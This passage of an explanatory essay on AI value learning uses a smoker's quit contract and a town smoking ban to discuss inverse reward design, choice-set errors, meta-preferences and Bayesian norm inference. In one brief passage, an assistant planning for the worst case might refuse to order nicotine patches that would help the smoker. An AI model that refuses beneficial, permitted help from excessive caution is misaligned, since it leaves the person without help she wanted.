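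Ghosal and colleagues estimated β by giving people a known goal and observing how often they made mistakes in pursuing it. In a test with seven people, using the estimates improved what a program learned from watching them steer through a grid with slippery controls. The estimates made little difference when the participants compared two routes, because they did that almost perfectly. This method would be hard to apply to quit contracts, since researchers can't assign a smoker a sincere wish to quit.

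A better β also can't correct every bias. In simulations, it helped when people were shortsighted, but not when they overestimated the chance of good outcomes. People who buy commitment contracts are often overoptimistic in a similar way.

One simulation result gives limited support for using commitments as evidence. When the simulated people were very reliable, demonstrations were the most informative evidence, but when they were unreliable, comparisons between two options were more informative. Signing or refusing a contract resembles a comparison between two futures, and daily conduct resembles a long demonstration. But the program in these simulations could choose the most informative comparison to offer, whereas a company that sells contracts chooses what to offer for other reasons.

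### Applying the model to a law

To interpret the town's smoking ban with this model, the learner needs information about who chose it, what else they could have chosen and what they expected to happen.

If the town council passed the ban, the ban is evidence of what council members wanted, which may include reelection. To learn what residents wanted, the learner needs a second likelihood ratio. Suppose a council would pass such a ban 60 percent of the time if most residents wanted it and 30 percent of the time if they didn't. The ban is then only 2-to-1 evidence that most residents wanted it.

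Errors about which options a person considered can be just as misleading. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one she notices. A robot that assumes she also considered the cheaper, larger packet will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. In simulations, such errors often made no difference to what the robot did, but in the worst cases they led it to infer the opposite of the truth.

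Suppose the council banned smoking inside bars but not on their terraces. A council member values the indoor ban at 2. Extending it to terraces would be worth another 1 if she objects to outdoor smoke and −1 if she would rather tolerate it. If β is 1 and she could choose no ban, an indoor ban or a full ban, she picks the indoor ban 26 percent of the time if she objects and 67 percent of the time if she is tolerant. Picking the indoor ban is therefore evidence that she is tolerant, with a likelihood ratio of about 2.6 to 1. But if state law prevents towns from regulating terraces, she picks the indoor ban 88 percent of the time either way, so her choice is not evidence about terraces. A learner that didn't know about the state law would become more confident that she tolerates outdoor smoke even if she objects to it.

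The grounding function should also use the outcomes lawmakers expected, which may differ from those their law describes. An insincere promise of free speech may show only that a ruler wants foreign aid, and a lawmaker may vote against a pollution fee because they expect everyone to keep dumping.

### Ranking preferences by level

Armstrong, who proved with Mindermann that behavior alone can't determine a reward function, has sketched a learner that ranks preferences instead of weighing all the evidence on one scale. In the online essay *Learning (meta-)preferences*, the learner starts with a person's revealed preferences and corrects them for biases, counting something as a bias only if the person regards it as one at some level. If someone acts on a prejudice but wishes not to be prejudiced, that wish is a higher-order preference, much like Frankfurt's second-order desires, and it takes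 precedence. Once the learner was sure that the smoker's contract expressed such a preference, it would give that preference priority however much the person smoked.

The essay describes several difficulties with this idea. Wanting to stop procrastinating is good, but perhaps not if stopping also makes a person less imaginative, and it is unclear how to weigh the two. People also have only a rough idea of their higher-order preferences, and an AI system could influence their answers by choosing which questions to ask. The learner could rely on a person's behavior over the past year, which it can no longer change, but it might still have to guess what she would have endorsed if asked.

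Higher-order preferences can also be wrong about particular cases. Many people would like their choice between two desserts not to depend on what else is on the menu. But a polite guest may take the second-largest slice of cake because taking the largest would look greedy. If someone else took the largest slice first, she would choose a smaller one. The essay's solution is an even higher-order preference that endorses her politeness in this case.

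That solution works for the guest, who can see why her general rule doesn't fit, but not for the woman with anorexia, who may endorse her vow at every level. The learner would also still have to estimate likelihoods, because it would need to determine whether a signature expressed a higher-order preference or the salesman's persistence.

### Reading a rule in light of what its authors foresaw

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who writes a reward function for a robot. She wants the robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass where possible. She expects to use the robot only on grass and dirt, so her reward function doesn't penalize lava. A robot that follows the function literally may drive into lava.

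Inverse reward design treats the goal Alice wrote as evidence of what she wants, and assumes she wrote it for the conditions she had in mind. A reward function that penalizes lava would have led to the same behavior on grass and dirt as the one she wrote, so both fit the evidence equally well. The robot therefore remains uncertain about lava. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, robots that planned for the worst plausible reward function entered lava much less often than robots that followed the written goal.

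The smoker's contract shows why this could matter for commitments. Suppose that in April, two months before her nicotine test, her doctor recommends nicotine patches. The contract is good evidence that she wants to stop smoking but almost no evidence about whether she wants to avoid patches, even though a literal reading suggests that she does. In January she was thinking only of cigarettes, and avoiding nicotine then meant the same thing as avoiding cigarettes.

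However, an assistant that prepared for the worst might refuse to order the patches, even though they could help the smoker quit. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid a giant pot of gold as well as lava. They suggest that the robot could ask its designer further questions. This would work for the smoker, but not for the framers of an eighteenth-century constitution.

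The method also assumes that designers make fairly simple errors while trying to achieve the true goal, but lawmakers who protect their own interests err in a consistent direction. A learner that treated the slave-trade clause as a clumsy attempt to serve everyone would misinterpret it.

Comparing rules from different settings can help a value learner. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has designers write a separate reward function for each environment and treats all of them as evidence of one underlying goal. A learner could similarly compare smoking bans from a college town, a mining town and a beach resort. But if the towns copied one another's bans, as drafters of constitutions often copy other constitutions, a hundred bans might contain little more information than one.

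### Inferring norms from conduct

A learner can discover what people expect of one another without a written law. In *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, Tan and Ong (2019) studied how people infer such norms from others' actions. They recruited 200 Americans to judge two short stories. In one, Bailey finishes a meal and leaves the tray on the table, although the restaurant has a place to return trays. Casey sees this and can either ask Bailey to return the tray or say nothing.

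When Bailey left the tray, participants became less confident that there was a norm of returning trays, but they became more confident again if Casey objected. Tan and Ong compared their answers with Bayesian models in which norms apply to everyone while desires belong to individuals. A model in which norms affected both desires and actions predicted participants' answers well, with an average correlation of 0.94 across the two stories. A model with only norms did much worse on both stories, while a model with only desires did as well on the tray story but worse on the other, which was about littering. In the smoker's town, a learner could use the same method to distinguish a man who doesn't smoke in bars because he dislikes it from one who would like to but expects someone to object.

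Norm learning of this kind still makes many errors. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Tan, 2024) simulated agents that gathered apples and kept a river clean. A newcomer watched three experienced agents, who followed five norms, and considered 68 possible norms. After 300 steps, it had identified 83 percent of the real norms on average, but only 32 percent of the norms it inferred were real. For example, it inferred a ban on moving when the river was very dirty, because the others always cleaned the river before it got that dirty.

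The newcomer was also only about 40 percent confident that farmers were obliged to pay cleaners in apples, though the obligation was real. Farmers had to run after the cleaners to pay them and often failed, so the newcomer tended to infer that the obligation didn't exist. A learner could make the same mistake about any promise that is hard to keep, such as a promise to quit smoking. Even a real norm may not reflect what people value. When Oldenburg and Tan started a group without any norms, its members came to share many that served no purpose.

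### Aligning AI with agreed norms

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning AI systems with agreed standards instead of preferences. For a personal AI system, those would be the standards of a good assistant. Such an assistant recognizes that a person's values can take priority over her immediate requests. When a choice is hard, it helps her make an informed decision and doesn't pretend to know which option is best.

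The smoker's assistant could then follow a rule that its users and other affected people had agreed on. For example, if she asked it in writing not to order cigarettes, it might comply until she cancelled the request with a day's notice. The assistant wouldn't have to determine whether she values quitting more than smoking. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people with different values can agree on rules more easily than on a ranking of all possible outcomes. Following a limited set of rules would also be easier for an AI system than inferring and satisfying everyone's preferences.

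People may fail to agree even on rules. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that each person can have an AI system that serves her own goals if it hardly affects anyone else. They hope people will at least negotiate minimal safety standards for systems that could seriously harm others. They also suggest using norms that people would agree to if they negotiated, so that people don't have to negotiate every new situation.

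Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that many existing norms are oppressive, so a designer who follows this last suggestion can't simply adopt whatever rules a town already has. To predict what the smoker and her neighbors would agree to, the designer again needs evidence of what each of them cares about, including her contract, their votes and how many packs she buys.
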